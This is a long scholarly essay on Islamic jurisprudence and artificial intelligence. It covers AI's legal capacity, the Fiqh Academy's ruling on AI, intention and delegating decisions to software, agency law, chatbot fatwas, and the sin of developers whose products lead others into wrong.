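The 33 papers for the Doha session are the best evidence of how present-day jurists reason about step 3. In a narrative review, which lacks the fixed protocol of a systematic review, Ashaari and colleagues grouped the papers under five headings: capacity, responsibility, liability, imitation of God's creation, and alteration of it. A paper could appear under several headings, and ten appear under none. One of the reviewers, Irwan Mohd Subri, wrote one of the 33, but it is among those ten.

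The eight papers on capacity agree that AI is not accountable because it lacks full reason, free will and moral awareness, and this agreement is the review's firmest finding. The reviewers conclude that AI has no *dhimma* and cannot validly make a contract or perform an act of worship. The other 25 papers had other main subjects, so they are not evidence of dissent.

The eight differ over how much to leave open. The reviewers call one paper very firm and three firm, rate two as moderate, and find the remaining two more open. The most open is paper 25, by Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia according to their list. It sets out three possible statuses:

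1. AI has no legal capacity at all.
2. AI has a limited form of the lower level, fitness to hold rights and duties.
3. AI could reach the higher level, fitness to act with legal effect, in certain contexts.

The third status can be reconciled with the paper's denial that AI is accountable, as the Hanafi example of the seven-year-old child shows. The paper would recognise AI's functions in commerce, such as managing assets or carrying out automated contracts, but not in matters that require intention and moral awareness. Responsibility before God would stay with the people who design, own and use the system. The paper also calls for new ijtihad (a qualified jurist's own reasoning to a ruling), with help from technologists and lawyers.

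Since reason, will and awareness are all capacities, the eight papers seem to rest on the capacity view. The reviewers criticize most of the papers for not distinguishing narrow AI, which does one kind of task, from artificial general intelligence, which could match human thinking on all kinds of tasks. They think it reasonable to deny that narrow AI is accountable, because it has no will or self-awareness. They depart from the capacity view when they turn to general AI. They allow that it might show critical thinking, moral awareness and even consciousness, but hold that it still would not be accountable, because it would be a human creation without a soul or taklif.

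None of these three reasons is conclusive. The claim that general AI would lack taklif is itself in dispute. The fact that humans would have made it matters only if the maker's identity affects accountability, which the reviewers do not argue. The lack of a soul is the most serious of the three reasons. It is rather like the address view, because the Qur'an describes God breathing his spirit into Adam, and no engineer can do that. But verse 17:85 says that people have little knowledge of the spirit, so a jurist could hardly test a machine for one. The reviewers' position would be more consistent if they said openly that only God's address makes a creature accountable.

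### Resolution 258 and the sessions after it

The Academy's Council adopted none of this reasoning. Resolution 258, from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, makes the development and use of AI permissible by default, on six conditions:

1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
2. AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
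4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. Its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

The text does not mention taklif, capacity or responsibility. A court or hospital that let software make decisions could in principle meet all six conditions. An opponent could still argue under the second condition that handing over such decisions does harm, but this practical objection would need evidence about particular systems.

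The study that the Council recommended concerns legal personality, the status that lets a company own property and owe money in its own name. Ashaari and colleagues doubt that AI qualifies even for this, because a company, unlike an AI system, has people who represent it and a structure of responsibility behind it. But lawmakers could build such a structure around an AI system, and one of the Doha papers cautiously proposes something similar. Granting AI legal personality would not affect step 3, because companies already have it and no jurist thinks that a company will stand before God.

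The Council's next session met in Putrajaya, Malaysia, from 30 November to 3 December 2026. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported that the session had 139 papers before it on seven themes, including AI and digital communication. Committees were still drafting the resolutions on the last day, according to Louay Ali of the Egyptian newspaper Youm7, so the May 2025 text was then still the Academy's most recent ruling on AI.

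## Intention, and whether a machine's decision can be a moral act

Step 3 does not establish that delegation is wrong, because a machine that cannot be accountable may still do useful work for someone who is. Many writers look for the missing reason in intention (*niyya*), the purpose in a person's heart by which God judges their acts. If an act has moral worth only when someone intends it, and machines intend nothing, a machine's decision may have no moral worth.

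The idea comes from a hadith that Umar repeated from the pulpit and that al-Bukhari placed first in his collection. Literally translated, it begins "actions are only by intentions". Muhammad adds that people will have only what they intended, and gives the example of emigrating, as his followers did from Mecca to Medina. If one man emigrates for the sake of God and his messenger, and another to make money or marry a particular woman, only the first has emigrated to God, even if they make the same journey.

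### What intention does

The Arabic phrase has no verb, so translators must decide what about an action depends on intention. The House of Islam's *Mishkat al-Masabih* has "Deeds are to be judged only by intentions". In QuranX's *Sahih Bukhari / Hadith 1*, only "the reward of deeds" depends on intentions, and Ghamidi.tv's *The Significance of Intention Behind Good Deeds* narrows this further to the reward of pious deeds. Jurists likewise had to decide whether intention determines an act's validity, in which case an act done without it does not count, or only its reward, in which case the act may count but earn the person nothing.

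In worship, validity usually depends on intention. Powers (2006), in *Intent in Islamic Law*, a study of medieval Sunni legal manuals, argues that jurists treated intent as a defining element of many acts they regulated. Someone who goes without food from dawn to sunset only because of a blood test has not fasted in the religious sense, because they did not intend it as worship. Yahia (2006), in a review also titled *Intent in Islamic Law*, explains that intention distinguishes worship from habit, and a person at prayer from an automaton making the same movements.

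Intention also distinguishes one act of worship from another. Zakat is the alms that Muslims with enough savings must give every year, normally 2.5 per cent, to groups listed in verse 9:60, such as the poor. According to Dar al-Ifta's *The Importance of Forming the Intention at the Time of Paying Zakat*, a ruling from Egypt's fatwa authority, a gift to eligible people counts as zakat if the giver intended it as zakat when paying, and otherwise as ordinary charity. Intention can also determine whether zakat is owed. In the Shafi'i manual quoted in Central Mosque's *Zakah in the Shaf'ae Madhab*, a man who buys cloth to resell may owe zakat on it, but he owes none if he buys it without meaning to trade in it.

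Finally, intention affects blame. In criminal law it largely determines how serious an offence is and what the penalty should be. Judges cannot observe intention directly, so, as Yahia notes, they infer it from outward signs such as the means the offender used.

### Acts that need no intention

Most jurists think that washing filth off a garment needs no intention, so if rain rinses it clean, its owner can pray in it. A debt is settled once the creditor has the money, whatever the debtor intended, though a debtor who pays in order to obey God may also earn a reward. A guest who breaks his host's jar in his sleep still owes him for it. Yahia adds that intention has no place in inheritance law, which gives heirs fixed shares.

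The schools disagree about whether ablution, the washing before prayer, requires intention. Renascence Foundation's *Intention for Ablution* quotes the explanation of the Andalusian jurist Ibn Rushd (Averroes, d. 1198). Malik and al-Shafi'i required intention because they considered ablution pure ritual, like prayer. Abu Hanifa did not, because he thought it resembled washing off dirt, which has a purpose that reason can grasp. So in his view a man who washes the required parts of his body just to cool down is ready to pray.

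Abu Hanifa's two leading students disagreed about whether a man who needs a full ritual bath has had one if he climbs into a well to fetch a bucket and ends up underwater. Muhammad al-Shaybani thought he had, and Abu Yusuf thought he had not. Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), a fierce critic of the Hanafis, asked why they required intention for dry ablution, performed with earth when there is no water, but not for washing with water, since both prepare a person for the same prayer.

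The disagreement suggests a test for AI. If the point of a task is a result, it doesn't matter that a machine has no intention. Payroll software that transfers wages settles the employer's debt, even if the employer is asleep. But a loudspeaker playing a recorded prayer has not prayed, and neither has the person who switched it on. Anyone who relies on the hadith to argue for a ban on delegation therefore has to show that moral decisions are more like prayer than like paying wages. Some probably are, but we cannot tell which from the hadith alone.

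### Intention given in advance

A machine's output has no intention of its own, so the intention that matters belongs to the person who sets the task or adopts the result. A manager who reads a recommendation, agrees with it and acts on it intends the act, just as she would if a colleague had suggested it. The case is harder for someone who sets up a system, because they may do so months before it makes its decisions and may never see any of them.

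Islamic law has long accepted intentions formed in advance. In a report in Malik's hadith collection, Umar's son says that only someone who resolves before dawn to fast is really fasting. Jurists disagree about whether one intention is enough for all of Ramadan. Aisha Bewley's *On Fasting* explains that Malikis think it is, because God commanded the month as a single fast. Others require a new intention for each day, because breaking one day's fast leaves the other days intact.

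One could likewise ask whether a bank that runs loan software for a year has done one thing or made fifty thousand separate decisions. On the Maliki approach, a single intention might cover the year. But Malikis expect a person to renew the intention if illness or travel interrupts the fast, so by analogy an update that changes how the software decides would call for a new intention.

In a Hanbali manual on the website Living Islam, the fast of someone who sleeps all day is valid, but someone who is unconscious all day must make up the fast. The usual explanation is that a sleeper can be woken. A supervisor who would be alerted by an alarm and could then stop the software is arguably like the sleeper, while one who cannot find out what the software is doing is more like the unconscious person.

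Zakat paid through a proxy is a better comparison for loan software than fasting is. A fasting person only has to refrain from certain things, so he has nothing new to decide while he sleeps, but the software makes a new decision about each applicant.

*Zakat Through Proxy*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, permits paying zakat through a proxy on the ground that zakat concerns property, and people may use proxies to pay debts or return borrowed goods. The office's *Setting Intention of Paying Zakat* says the owner must intend zakat when handing over the money. The proxy need not intend anything when distributing it, though it is better if they do, and their intention does not make up for the owner's lack of one. National Zakat Foundation's *Intention (niyyat) when paying Zakat* adds that three of the four Sunni schools also accept an intention formed when the owner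 sets the money aside.

So one intention can cover payments to people the owner will never meet, which is a serious problem for the view that every decision needs its own intention. Institutions already rely on this. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR (2021), reports that the Tabah Foundation in Abu Dhabi concluded, after consulting leading scholars, that the agency could collect and distribute zakat if it met the basic conditions of one legal school.

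The Malaysian office allows a non-Muslim, or a child old enough to understand what they are doing, to deliver zakat as the owner's proxy only if the owner personally decides who receives it. Critics of delegation can argue that it would be odd to give software more freedom than such a child.

### An alms programme that picks recipients

Suppose Salma gives £500 of zakat to a charity. Forty thousand people have applied for help, and the charity's software scores them and pays the two thousand it ranks as poorest. No one looks at individual names. One payment goes to Karim, who owns three flats the software failed to find, while a widow with nothing receives none.

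Salma's intention is valid, since she meant the money as zakat when she gave it. Whether anyone has chosen the recipients depends on how the software works. If the charity's director wrote a rule that puts households with no savings and an income below a certain level first, and the software only applies it, he has arguably chosen them by description. If the software learned to identify needy applicants from old case files, and no one at the charity can state its rule, it is hard to say that any person chose. The Malaysian condition would probably allow the first system and rule out the second. Salma could ask the charity to have a person approve the list, but that helps only if the person checks it.

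The payment to Karim may not count as zakat. According to Alim's *Fiqh-us-Sunnah*, Abu Hanifa and al-Shaybani thought that someone who gives zakat to an ineligible person by mistake need not pay again. Malik, al-Shafi'i and Abu Yusuf thought they must pay again, as with an unpaid debt, and Ahmad ibn Hanbal is reported to have held both views. In Thaqalayn, an online collection of Shi'i hadith, an imam gives the stricter answer. The comparison with debt fits Shafi'i law, where the poor already own their share of the money once the year is up. The widow has therefore lost money that belonged to people like her, and Salma's good intentions do not restore it.

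The Hanafi answer is conditional. Al-Marghinani (d. 1197), who wrote one of the school's standard manuals, excused the mistake only if the giver had looked into the matter and thought the recipient eligible. Someone who gave while in doubt, without checking, had to pay again unless the recipient turned out to be poor. By analogy, the payment could stand if the charity had tested its software against cases that staff had investigated and found it reliable, but this reasoning would not excuse the mistake if it had simply trusted a brochure.

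Salma still has her reward. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 1421*, a man goes out on three nights to give alms and unknowingly gives them to a thief, an adulteress and a rich man. He is then told that the thief may stop stealing, the woman may give up adultery and the rich man may learn to be generous. In the version in Hadith Unlocked's *Zakāh (Ritual Charity)*, he is also told that his charity "has been accepted". In *Riyad as-Salihin 5*, a father leaves money for charity with a man in the mosque, and his own son takes it. Muhammad tells the father that he has his reward for what he intended, and lets the son keep the money. Those who want Salma to pay again can reply that these stories are about voluntary giving.

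Blame depends on what each person knew and should have checked. Salma has done nothing wrong if she chose the charity with reasonable care. Karim has sinned if he hid his flats. The director has sinned if he knew the software often missed property and kept using it, and probably also if he never tried to find out. The software has not sinned, though the charity may still have to compensate someone.

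### How much a general intention covers

The director's case shows that a person's exact intention matters. If he intends to help the poor, and uses the software because he has good evidence that it finds them, the payment to Karim is a mistake in carrying out a good intention. If he intends to pay whomever the software ranks highest, every payment fits his intention, including Karim's, but only because that intention has nothing to do with poverty.

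The argument from intention therefore supports a limited conclusion. People may intend thousands of later decisions in advance, provided they do so for a moral reason and have grounds for thinking the system serves it. The director could meet this test without seeing any of the cases, while a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen fails it even though he handles every one.

An AI system may produce outputs that no one intended. AbuTaleb and colleagues want jurists to consider whether a system can produce outputs "that the programmer neither intended nor could foresee" before they class it as a mere tool. It would be unfair to say the programmer meant these outputs. But a programmer who knows that a system is unpredictable, and releases it anyway, does intend to take that risk.

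### Is intention too weak a standard?

Hureyre Kam, a theologian at the University of Innsbruck, argues in *Navigating the Anthropocene* (2024) that following legal rulings and meaning well is too low a standard because it leaves a "moral blind spot" for large, slow harms. He imagines a Muslim soap company that poisons the water. The company can claim good intentions because soap improves public health, and it could easily get a fatwa approving its business. He also describes a politician who spreads misinformation about certain groups, has a fatwa permitting it, and insists that he is protecting the Muslim community.

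Kam wants to add an ethics of responsibility to complement intention and law. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we answer for whatever we have power over. This ethics would sometimes require people to give up things the law allows. Kam does not think taklif already covers this, because it gives believers a list of commands and prohibitions without requiring them to reach a moral position of their own.

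Part of this criticism applies better to popular habits than to classical theory. Al-Ghazali wrote that good intentions cannot turn a sin into a good deed, as when a man feeds the poor with someone else's money. He also did not accept ignorance as a general excuse, because people have a duty to learn. His view therefore does not excuse the politician. The soap company is a better example for Kam, because making and selling soap is lawful and the harm builds up gradually.

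AI systems can easily cause harm of that kind. Suppose Salma's charity relies on mobile phone records, and therefore never finds the poorest villages, where few people have phones. Every payment goes to someone who is poor, so a reviewer who checked each one would approve them all. The reviewer would notice the harm only by comparing the whole list with a map. Kam's criticism is a good reason to want more than good intentions, but it doesn't support keeping machines out of decisions. None of his three examples involves a machine that makes decisions.

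He acknowledges that thinking through distant consequences, as he proposes, slows decisions and can leave people exhausted or unable to decide. A caseworker could hardly do this for each of forty thousand applicants, but a charity could do it when it designs the system and again every few months.

### Do good decisions need an inner state?

Other critics think it is unnecessary to require intention. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent can do good or evil without having mental states. On this kind of view, software that gives the money to the right people has decided well, and there is no point in asking what it intended.

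Islamic law already accepts much of the functional view for repaying debts and washing clothes. Some jurists accept it for contracts too, and look only at what the parties explicitly declared. But the functional view explains only why a decision was correct, and the hadith is largely about who deserves credit for it.

In *Exploring the Potential of Blockchain Technology for AI Accountability*, Ramli (2025) proposes inferring an AI system's goals from its internal workings, treating them as its *niyya* (intention), and recording them with its actions in a log that nobody can alter. One way to infer the goals is to change the input and see whether the system would choose differently. The log would support a metaphorical Day of Judgment when the system is retired. Ramli concedes that defining an AI's intention remains difficult.

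Such a log could be useful to the director because it might show that the software was really ranking people by phone use. But a goal in this sense is only a pattern in how a system chooses, and even a chess program has one. The emigrant in the hadith travelled for God's sake, and Ramli's method would not detect that intention.

The functional view is least convincing when people value an act partly for its motive. When a victim's family waives the blood money, the killer's debt disappears. If the family's lawyer had set up a program that automatically waived every claim below a certain sum, it could cancel the debt just as effectively, but without anyone having forgiven the killer.

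## What a person may hand over to someone else

A victim's family may send a lawyer to waive the blood money, because the lawyer only announces a pardon the family has already decided on. Islamic law calls this agency (*wakala*), a contract by which one person authorises another to act for them. The rules of agency would be the most natural source for one version of the missing premise, that people may entrust a task only to someone who can answer for it.

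### Who may appoint, and who may act

The *Ottoman Majalla* (2012) is an online English text of the civil code that the Ottoman Empire compiled from Hanafi law in the 1870s. It allows people to appoint an agent only for something they could do themselves, so an insane man cannot appoint someone to sell his house. The agent must be sane, understand the business, and accept the task, which he can do by starting work. Itani, in *What Are the Conditions for a Valid Agency (Wakala) in Islam?*, explains that a buying agent must know that buyers give up money to get goods and be able to tell slight overcharging from gross overcharging. An agent who makes the purchase as a joke has bought nothing for the person who appointed him.

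In Hanafi law, an agent does not have to be an adult. A child of eight who understands buying and selling can sell a neighbour's bicycle for him, and the rights under the contract belong to the neighbour. The pen is still lifted from the child, meaning that the child is not an accountable person, so Hanafi law does not require an agent to be accountable. Other jurists are stricter. Al-Nafisah (2025), in *The Theory of Agency and Its Applications in Jurisprudential Rulings*, excludes both children and the insane. Shafi'is generally exclude children too, although they let a visitor enter a house on a child's word that the owner has invited him in.

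### Acts that only the person can do

| Act | Can someone else do it? | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a house or paying a debt | Yes | The result is the same whoever does it |
| Concluding a marriage contract | Yes | The agent passes on the principal's consent |
| Handing out zakat | Yes | The poor receive the money either way |
| Pilgrimage | Most schools allow it if the person cannot go | It combines bodily worship with expense |
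| One's own daily prayer | No | The purpose is that this person turns to God |
| Swearing an oath | No | The swearer risks God's punishment for lying |
| Giving testimony | No | Witnesses vouch for what they themselves know |

Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Egyptian Maliki whom Al-Nafisah quotes, gave the principle behind most of these answers. Some acts, such as repaying debts, returning deposits and distributing zakat, bring their benefit whoever performs them, and jurists agree that people may delegate those. Prayer is different because its benefit lies in the humility of the person praying. Islamic Finance News says that the owner must also calculate the zakat personally, but this seems too strict, since by al-Qarafi's principle a correct calculation serves its purpose whoever does it.

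The fullest argument for limiting what a person may delegate comes from the fourteenth-century Andalusian Maliki jurist al-Shatibi, in *The Reconciliation of the Fundamentals of Islamic Law*. He says that a person who has a deputy counts as having done what the deputy did. When an agent repays a loan, the creditor stops asking the debtor for money. But if one man bows before God in another's place, only the man who bows has humbled himself. Al-Shatibi adds that if people could send deputies to pray, they could also send deputies to have faith or be patient, and no duty would be personal any more. Some worldly acts are equally personal. Nobody can eat for someone else, and punishing another person for a theft would not deter the thief.

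Al-Shatibi's first evidence against delegating worship is "no bearer of burdens" and similar verses. This is a closer classical precedent for citing 6:164 against delegation than the dispute over selling goods without permission. But he applies the verse only to worship. He offers no proof that people may delegate sales, hiring and other ordinary dealings because he thinks it is obvious. A writer who cites the verse against using software to choose tenants is applying it where al-Shatibi did not.

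A single duty can have parts that a person may hand over and parts that they may not. In a hadith that Al-Nafisah cites, a woman called Khuwayla complains to Muhammad that her husband has repudiated her with a pre-Islamic formula. To atone, the husband must free a slave, which he cannot afford, or fast for two months. He is too old to fast, and nobody suggests that Khuwayla do it for him. The remaining option is to feed sixty poor people, but he has nothing to give them. Muhammad supplies a basket of dates, Khuwayla offers another, and he sends her to feed the sixty on her husband's behalf.

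### A machine as a tool

A shopping program may be better than most people at recognising gross overcharging, but it cannot be an agent. It cannot agree to serve, it does not mean to buy anything, and it can hold no rights or debts. The Majalla's rules assume an agent who can do all this. For example, if a man sends his agent to buy a cow and the agent buys a horse, the horse belongs to the agent, but a program cannot own anything. In Islamic law, programs that shop or book travel are tools, even though software companies call them "agents", and what they do counts as the user's own act.

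In classical law, the trained hunting animal is an example of a tool that moves by itself. Verse 5:4 allows Muslims to eat game that such animals catch for them. The person who slaughters an animal normally says God's name over it, and a hunter says it when he releases his dog. The dog's kill then counts as his. In one hadith, Muhammad tells the hunter Adi ibn Hatim not to eat the game if the dog has eaten some of it, since it may have been hunting for itself. He must also leave the game if a strange dog has joined the chase, because he named God only over his own dog.

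The rules on hunting with dogs offer a precedent, which the pilgrimage cases could not, for entrusting a religiously significant act to something that is not accountable. Someone must have trained the dog and sent it, the dog must be hunting for its master, and the master must know that his own dog made the kill. A program that had learned to pursue some other goal would be like a dog that eats the game instead of catching it for its master. The precedent is limited, though, because a dog chasing a hare has no moral question to decide.

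Treating the machine as a tool has two consequences. The first is that users are more exposed than principals. If a man carefully chooses an honest-seeming agent to sell his flat, and the agent lies to the buyer about the damp, the agent has sinned and the owner has not. If a program tells the same lie, there is no agent to blame. The owner has to ask whether he knew that it might lie, or should have checked. (The people who built it may also have sinned.)

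A person does not sin merely by using a machine to act for him. Someone who may sell a flat in person may also sell it by letter or through a program. Neither a machine nor another person, even a brother, can take his place in prayer or in swearing an oath.

Agency law does restrict agents, who may not pass a task to another agent unless the principal has allowed it or told them to act as they think fit. Suppose a widow asks her nephew to choose a buyer for her house, and he lets a program choose. The rule does not literally apply, because he has not appointed a second agent, but she wanted his judgment and did not get it. Delegating the choice is therefore wrong however well the program chooses, unless she agrees to it. Judges and governors also receive their powers from someone else, but under separate rules.

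### Following a scholar

Muslims regularly rely on other people's judgment about religious law, and the rules differ for experts and laypeople. A jurist qualified for *ijtihad* must follow the conclusion of his own reasoning and may not adopt a colleague's instead. Most jurists apply this even to questions he has not yet studied, because he is able to study them. This would also rule out adopting a chatbot's conclusion, since he may not adopt even a greater scholar's.

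Laypeople cannot derive religious rulings themselves, and Qur'an 16:43 tells them to "ask the people of knowledge". They must still choose whom to ask. Al-Ghazali compared a layperson to the father of a sick child. The father is to blame for the result if he treats the child with a medicine he chose himself, but not if he follows a doctor. When two doctors disagree, he is to blame if he ignores the one he believes to be better.

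A layperson also has to ask honestly. In another hadith, Muhammad tells a man to consult his own heart, whatever rulings people give him. If a husband tells the mufti that he divorced his wife in a blind rage when he was calm, the ruling he gets does not apply to his divorce.

Khadmi, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Mufti*, criticises people who rely on the saying "Assign the issue to a scholar and you are safe". Taken literally, the saying repeats al-Walid's offer to carry other people's burdens, with the scholar in his place. It is partly true, however, because a hadith in Abu Dawud's collection places the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge on the person who gave it. That sin is for his own careless answer, and a questioner who chose him with care bears none.

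A person who asks a chatbot has not asked the people of knowledge, and no mufti has given him a careless answer. His excuse then depends on how far the chatbot only gave him access to what the people of knowledge had written.

### Passing on rulings and issuing fatwas

This is why AbuTaleb and colleagues let software relay settled rulings but not issue fatwas. "Travellers may shorten their prayers" is a settled ruling. Whether a nurse who drives ninety kilometres to work every day counts as a traveller is a question for a mufti.

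The distinction is sound in principle but hard to maintain in a chatbot. A child who reads a ruling aloud reads the page that someone has opened for him, while a chatbot has to choose which ruling to give. If it gives the nurse the ruling on travellers, it has already judged that she is a traveller.

Ibn al-Humam, a fifteenth-century Hanafi, wrote that the fatwas of his day were not fatwas, because muftis were only repeating what earlier masters had said. He thought muftis should say when they were quoting, and should take each opinion from a well-known book or through a chain of teachers. Software that quoted a named manual and labeled the quotation as one could meet much the same standard.

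In his own experiment, Khadmi asked ChatGPT whether a Muslim woman may marry a non-Muslim man. It told him that some jurists allow it if the man is a Jew or a Christian. When he asked again, it said that most schools forbid it. The classical schools all forbid it, so the first answer was wrong even as transmission. He then described a husband who swore four times that his wife would be divorced if she did a certain thing, the first three times only to threaten her and the fourth in earnest. ChatGPT said that the threats did not count, without mentioning that jurists famously disagree about this. Ibn Taymiyya would have accepted that answer, but in the usual view of the four Sunni schools such an oath takes effect once the wife does the thing, whatever the husband meant.

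AbuTaleb and colleagues report that legal AI tools invented material in 17 to 34 per cent of tests in early 2024, and that newer models rarely make up citations but still misjudge which precedent fits a case. They acknowledge that, for many Muslims living as minorities, the alternative to a chatbot is no guidance at all. They still put accuracy first, because a wrong fatwa may endanger a community's faith, while a late one rarely does. That policy is reasonable for a community but less helpful to a convert in a small town who needs an answer soon.

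### What the fatwa bodies say

Official bodies mostly forbid relying on AI for fatwas, while allowing scholars to use it. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta rules in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that using AI is permissible in principle but relying on it for a fatwa is not. One reason it gives is that a mufti must be an accountable Muslim, which would exclude software permanently. The other is that "no current applications" have the knowledge and flexibility of a human mufti, which would leave room for a new ruling if the applications improve.

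Egypt's fatwa authority later took two similar positions. In January 2026 it forbade Muslims to rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). In *Resolving Family Issues*, ‘Ayyad writes as Egypt's Grand Mufti that a teenager who asks an AI system a religious question has not necessarily done wrong. But he says that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility, and that the teenager should also consult a scholar on serious matters. He worries most about marriages, since someone who reads that a divorce has taken effect may act on it at once.

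In an article for Jordan's Iftaa' Department, *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, al-Sharif (2026) says muftis may use AI to collect opinions, index evidence and search old fatwas, but they must review its output and tell the questioner that the fatwa is a human being's work. He also argues that muftis may not delegate issuing fatwas to a machine, because they carry the whole responsibility. This argument has the same gap as the original one, since a mufti could carry the whole responsibility for a fatwa that software wrote. His better reason is that a mufti may not pass on a ruling whose context and effects he does not understand.

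Some authorities were once more open to using AI for fatwas. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that Dubai's Islamic affairs department set up a "Virtual Ifta'" programme in 2019, which the government dropped within two years as its interest shifted to business uses of AI. Egypt announced its own AI-enhanced fatwa system in January 2020.

### The objection that teachers program scholars

Critics of the ban say that teachers and culture "program" human scholars as well. A Hanafi from Lahore and a Maliki from Fez may answer the same question differently, largely because of where they studied. AbuTaleb and colleagues reply that a scholar has moral agency and spiritual insight that training cannot explain. Since a materialist would reject this, they also argue that even if training produced both the scholar and the model, only the scholar has intention, reasoning that others can examine, and personal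 liability. They call this "accountable authorship" and say that *ijtihad* presupposes it.

The point about reasoning is the weakest of the three. A model can write out its reasons at length, and many historical fatwas consist of one word. Nobody can be sure that the reasons a model writes are the ones that produced its answer, but people also sometimes decide first and find reasons afterwards. Liability is the strongest point, because better training would not make a model liable.

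A scholar can be liable for a text he did not write. In the Ottoman Empire, clerks in the chief mufti's office worded each question so that he could write just "yes" or "no" underneath. Ebussuud, who held the post in the sixteenth century, reportedly answered more than 1,400 questions in one day, or about two a minute, and these were still his fatwas. A scholar therefore does not seem to need to do all the work on a text to be accountable as its author, and AbuTaleb and colleagues go beyond their own argument when they insist that all analysis and reasoning come from human scholars.

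They could answer that Ebussuud's clerks were trained jurists who answered to God for their drafts, and that he knew the law well enough to spot a mistake at a glance. The first point does not apply to software, so the mufti's own ability to spot mistakes matters more. A mufti who signs a fatwa drafted by a program is its author only if he would have noticed had it been wrong.

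## Developers and the sin of starting a wrong that others follow

A mufti who signs a fatwa written by a program is accountable for it, but the program's developers may be accountable too. According to several passages in the Qur'an and hadith, a person who leads others into wrong carries a burden that grows with the number of followers.

### The verses and hadiths

Verse 29:12 rejects the Meccan pagans' offer to carry other people's sins. The next verse adds that the pagans will carry "their own loads, and other loads besides their own", in an English translation of Ibn Kathir's fourteenth-century commentary, the *Tafsir*. Verse 16:25 concerns Meccans who dismissed the Qur'an as ancient fables. In Mustafa Khattab's translation (*An-Nahl 16:25*), they will bear their own burdens in full and "some of the burdens of those they mislead without knowledge". Ibn Kathir links verse 16:25 to al-Walid,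 the man who offered to carry other people's burdens. Al-Walid thought hard about how to discredit Muhammad and settled on calling the Qur'an magic, and the others agreed to repeat it.

Muhammad extended the idea to good deeds. In a hadith in Muslim's collection, he asks people in Medina to give to some destitute visitors. One man brings a bag of money he can hardly lift, and others follow his example until there are two heaps of food and clothing. Muhammad says that whoever sets a good precedent in Islam earns the reward for it and the reward of everyone who later acts on it. Whoever sets a bad one carries the burden for it and the burden of everyone who acts on it. The followers keep their full reward or burden in either case. The man with the bag set a good precedent by giving first, though charity was already an established practice.

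The most extreme example is Cain, whom Muslims call Qabil. In *Sahih al-Bukhari 3335*, Muhammad says that Adam's first son bears a share of every unjust murder, "for he was the first to start the tradition of murdering".

### Why this does not break the rule

These passages seem to contradict the rule that no soul bears another's burden. Commentators mostly answer that leading someone into a sin is a separate sin from the one the follower commits. In the modern commentaries that accompany *Sahih Bukhari 7321*, another version of the Cain hadith, Abdul Sattar al-Hammad distinguishes starting a crime from committing it and says Cain's share of the guilt is for starting it. Hafiz Muhammad Ameen also treats them as two crimes, so Cain's share does not reduce the later murderer's guilt.

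The answer works only if the follower's burden is not reduced. Al-Wahidi used this point to interpret the Arabic preposition in 16:25 that Khattab translates as "some of", which can mean either a part of something or its kind. If it meant a part, al-Wahidi argued, the followers would have less left to carry, which the hadith rules out. He concluded that leaders carry burdens of the same kind as their followers'. Al-Qurtubi agreed, and concluded that a leader's extra burden matches those of all his followers. *Al-Jalalayn*, a short fifteenth-century commentary that Hadith Unlocked gives in English, keeps the meaning "some" and says that leaders and followers share in the sin.

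Suppose ten people copy a fraud that one man devised. On al-Qurtubi's reading, he bears eleven burdens, one for his own fraud and one for each of theirs, and each of the ten still bears one. If he could take over their sins, he would have the same eleven and they would have none. Al-Walid's promise therefore gives no relief to the people who accept it and leaves him with more to carry.

It is less obvious why the sin of starting a wrong should keep growing for centuries as strangers take it up. Al-Razi answered that someone who starts an evil practice deserves a punishment equal to the combined punishment of everyone who copies him. The number of followers then measures how serious the original act was, and God can know that number from the start.

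### Conditions, settled and disputed

Three conditions follow fairly directly from the wording of the passages:

- The leader must have done something wrong. A man who opens an honest shop does not answer for a neighbour who opens a dishonest one.
- Other people must have followed his call or his example.
- The followers must be accountable, because the leader's extra burden is like their sins, and without sins there is nothing for it to match.

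It is unclear how much influence the second condition requires. Ameen calls every murderer a follower of Cain, which must include murderers who have never heard of him. By that standard, the first company to sell a harmful kind of app would answer for rivals who had the same idea independently. The story of the man with the bag suggests a narrower standard, since the others gave after seeing him give.

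The third condition creates a problem, because a person who follows bad advice in good faith, after taking reasonable care, may have no sin at all. If the leader's burden only matched his followers' sins, a liar would bear less the more convincing he was. The hadith that places the sin of an ignorant fatwa on the person who gave it solves much of this problem, because it treats the wrong as the adviser's from the beginning.

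Commentators disagree about whose ignorance 16:25 describes. Al-Zamakhshari thought it was the followers', but that it did not excuse them, since they should have used their reason to tell truth from falsehood. Al-Qurtubi thought it was the leaders who did not realise how much sin they were taking on. On his reading, a leader need not know the penalty to incur it. But he was discussing people who rejected the Qur'an, so applying his comment to an engineer who made an honest mistake would be a stretch.

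Repentance raises the hardest question for software, because a program can go on misleading people after its developer repents. Al-Hammad, citing the standard commentary on al-Bukhari, says that someone who repents of starting a wrong bears no share of the sins of those who later follow it. Sidi Abdullah al-Shinqiti, a Maliki jurist from what is now Mauritania who died around 1818, held that a person who sets a harm going and then repents has done his duty even if the harm continues. His examples include a man who renounces a false teaching that others still follow, and an archer who repents while his arrow is in the air. Al-Juwayni was stricter, and thought that a trespasser who repents and starts walking off the land is still sinning until he is out.

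If a company can still correct its chatbot, regret without a correction would hardly count as repentance. The company should probably also tell the people it misled. In Quran 2:160, God forgives people who hid his revelation if they repent, put things right and make the truth known.

### Developers, deployers and users

The doctrine applies most clearly when a product is deliberately designed to cause harm. Suppose a company builds a companion app that encourages married users to have affairs, because users who are having affairs keep paying. The company has invited people to do wrong, and those who accept are accountable adults. On al-Qurtubi's reading, the people who approved the design bear sin equal to that of every affair it led to, and the users still bear their own sins in full.

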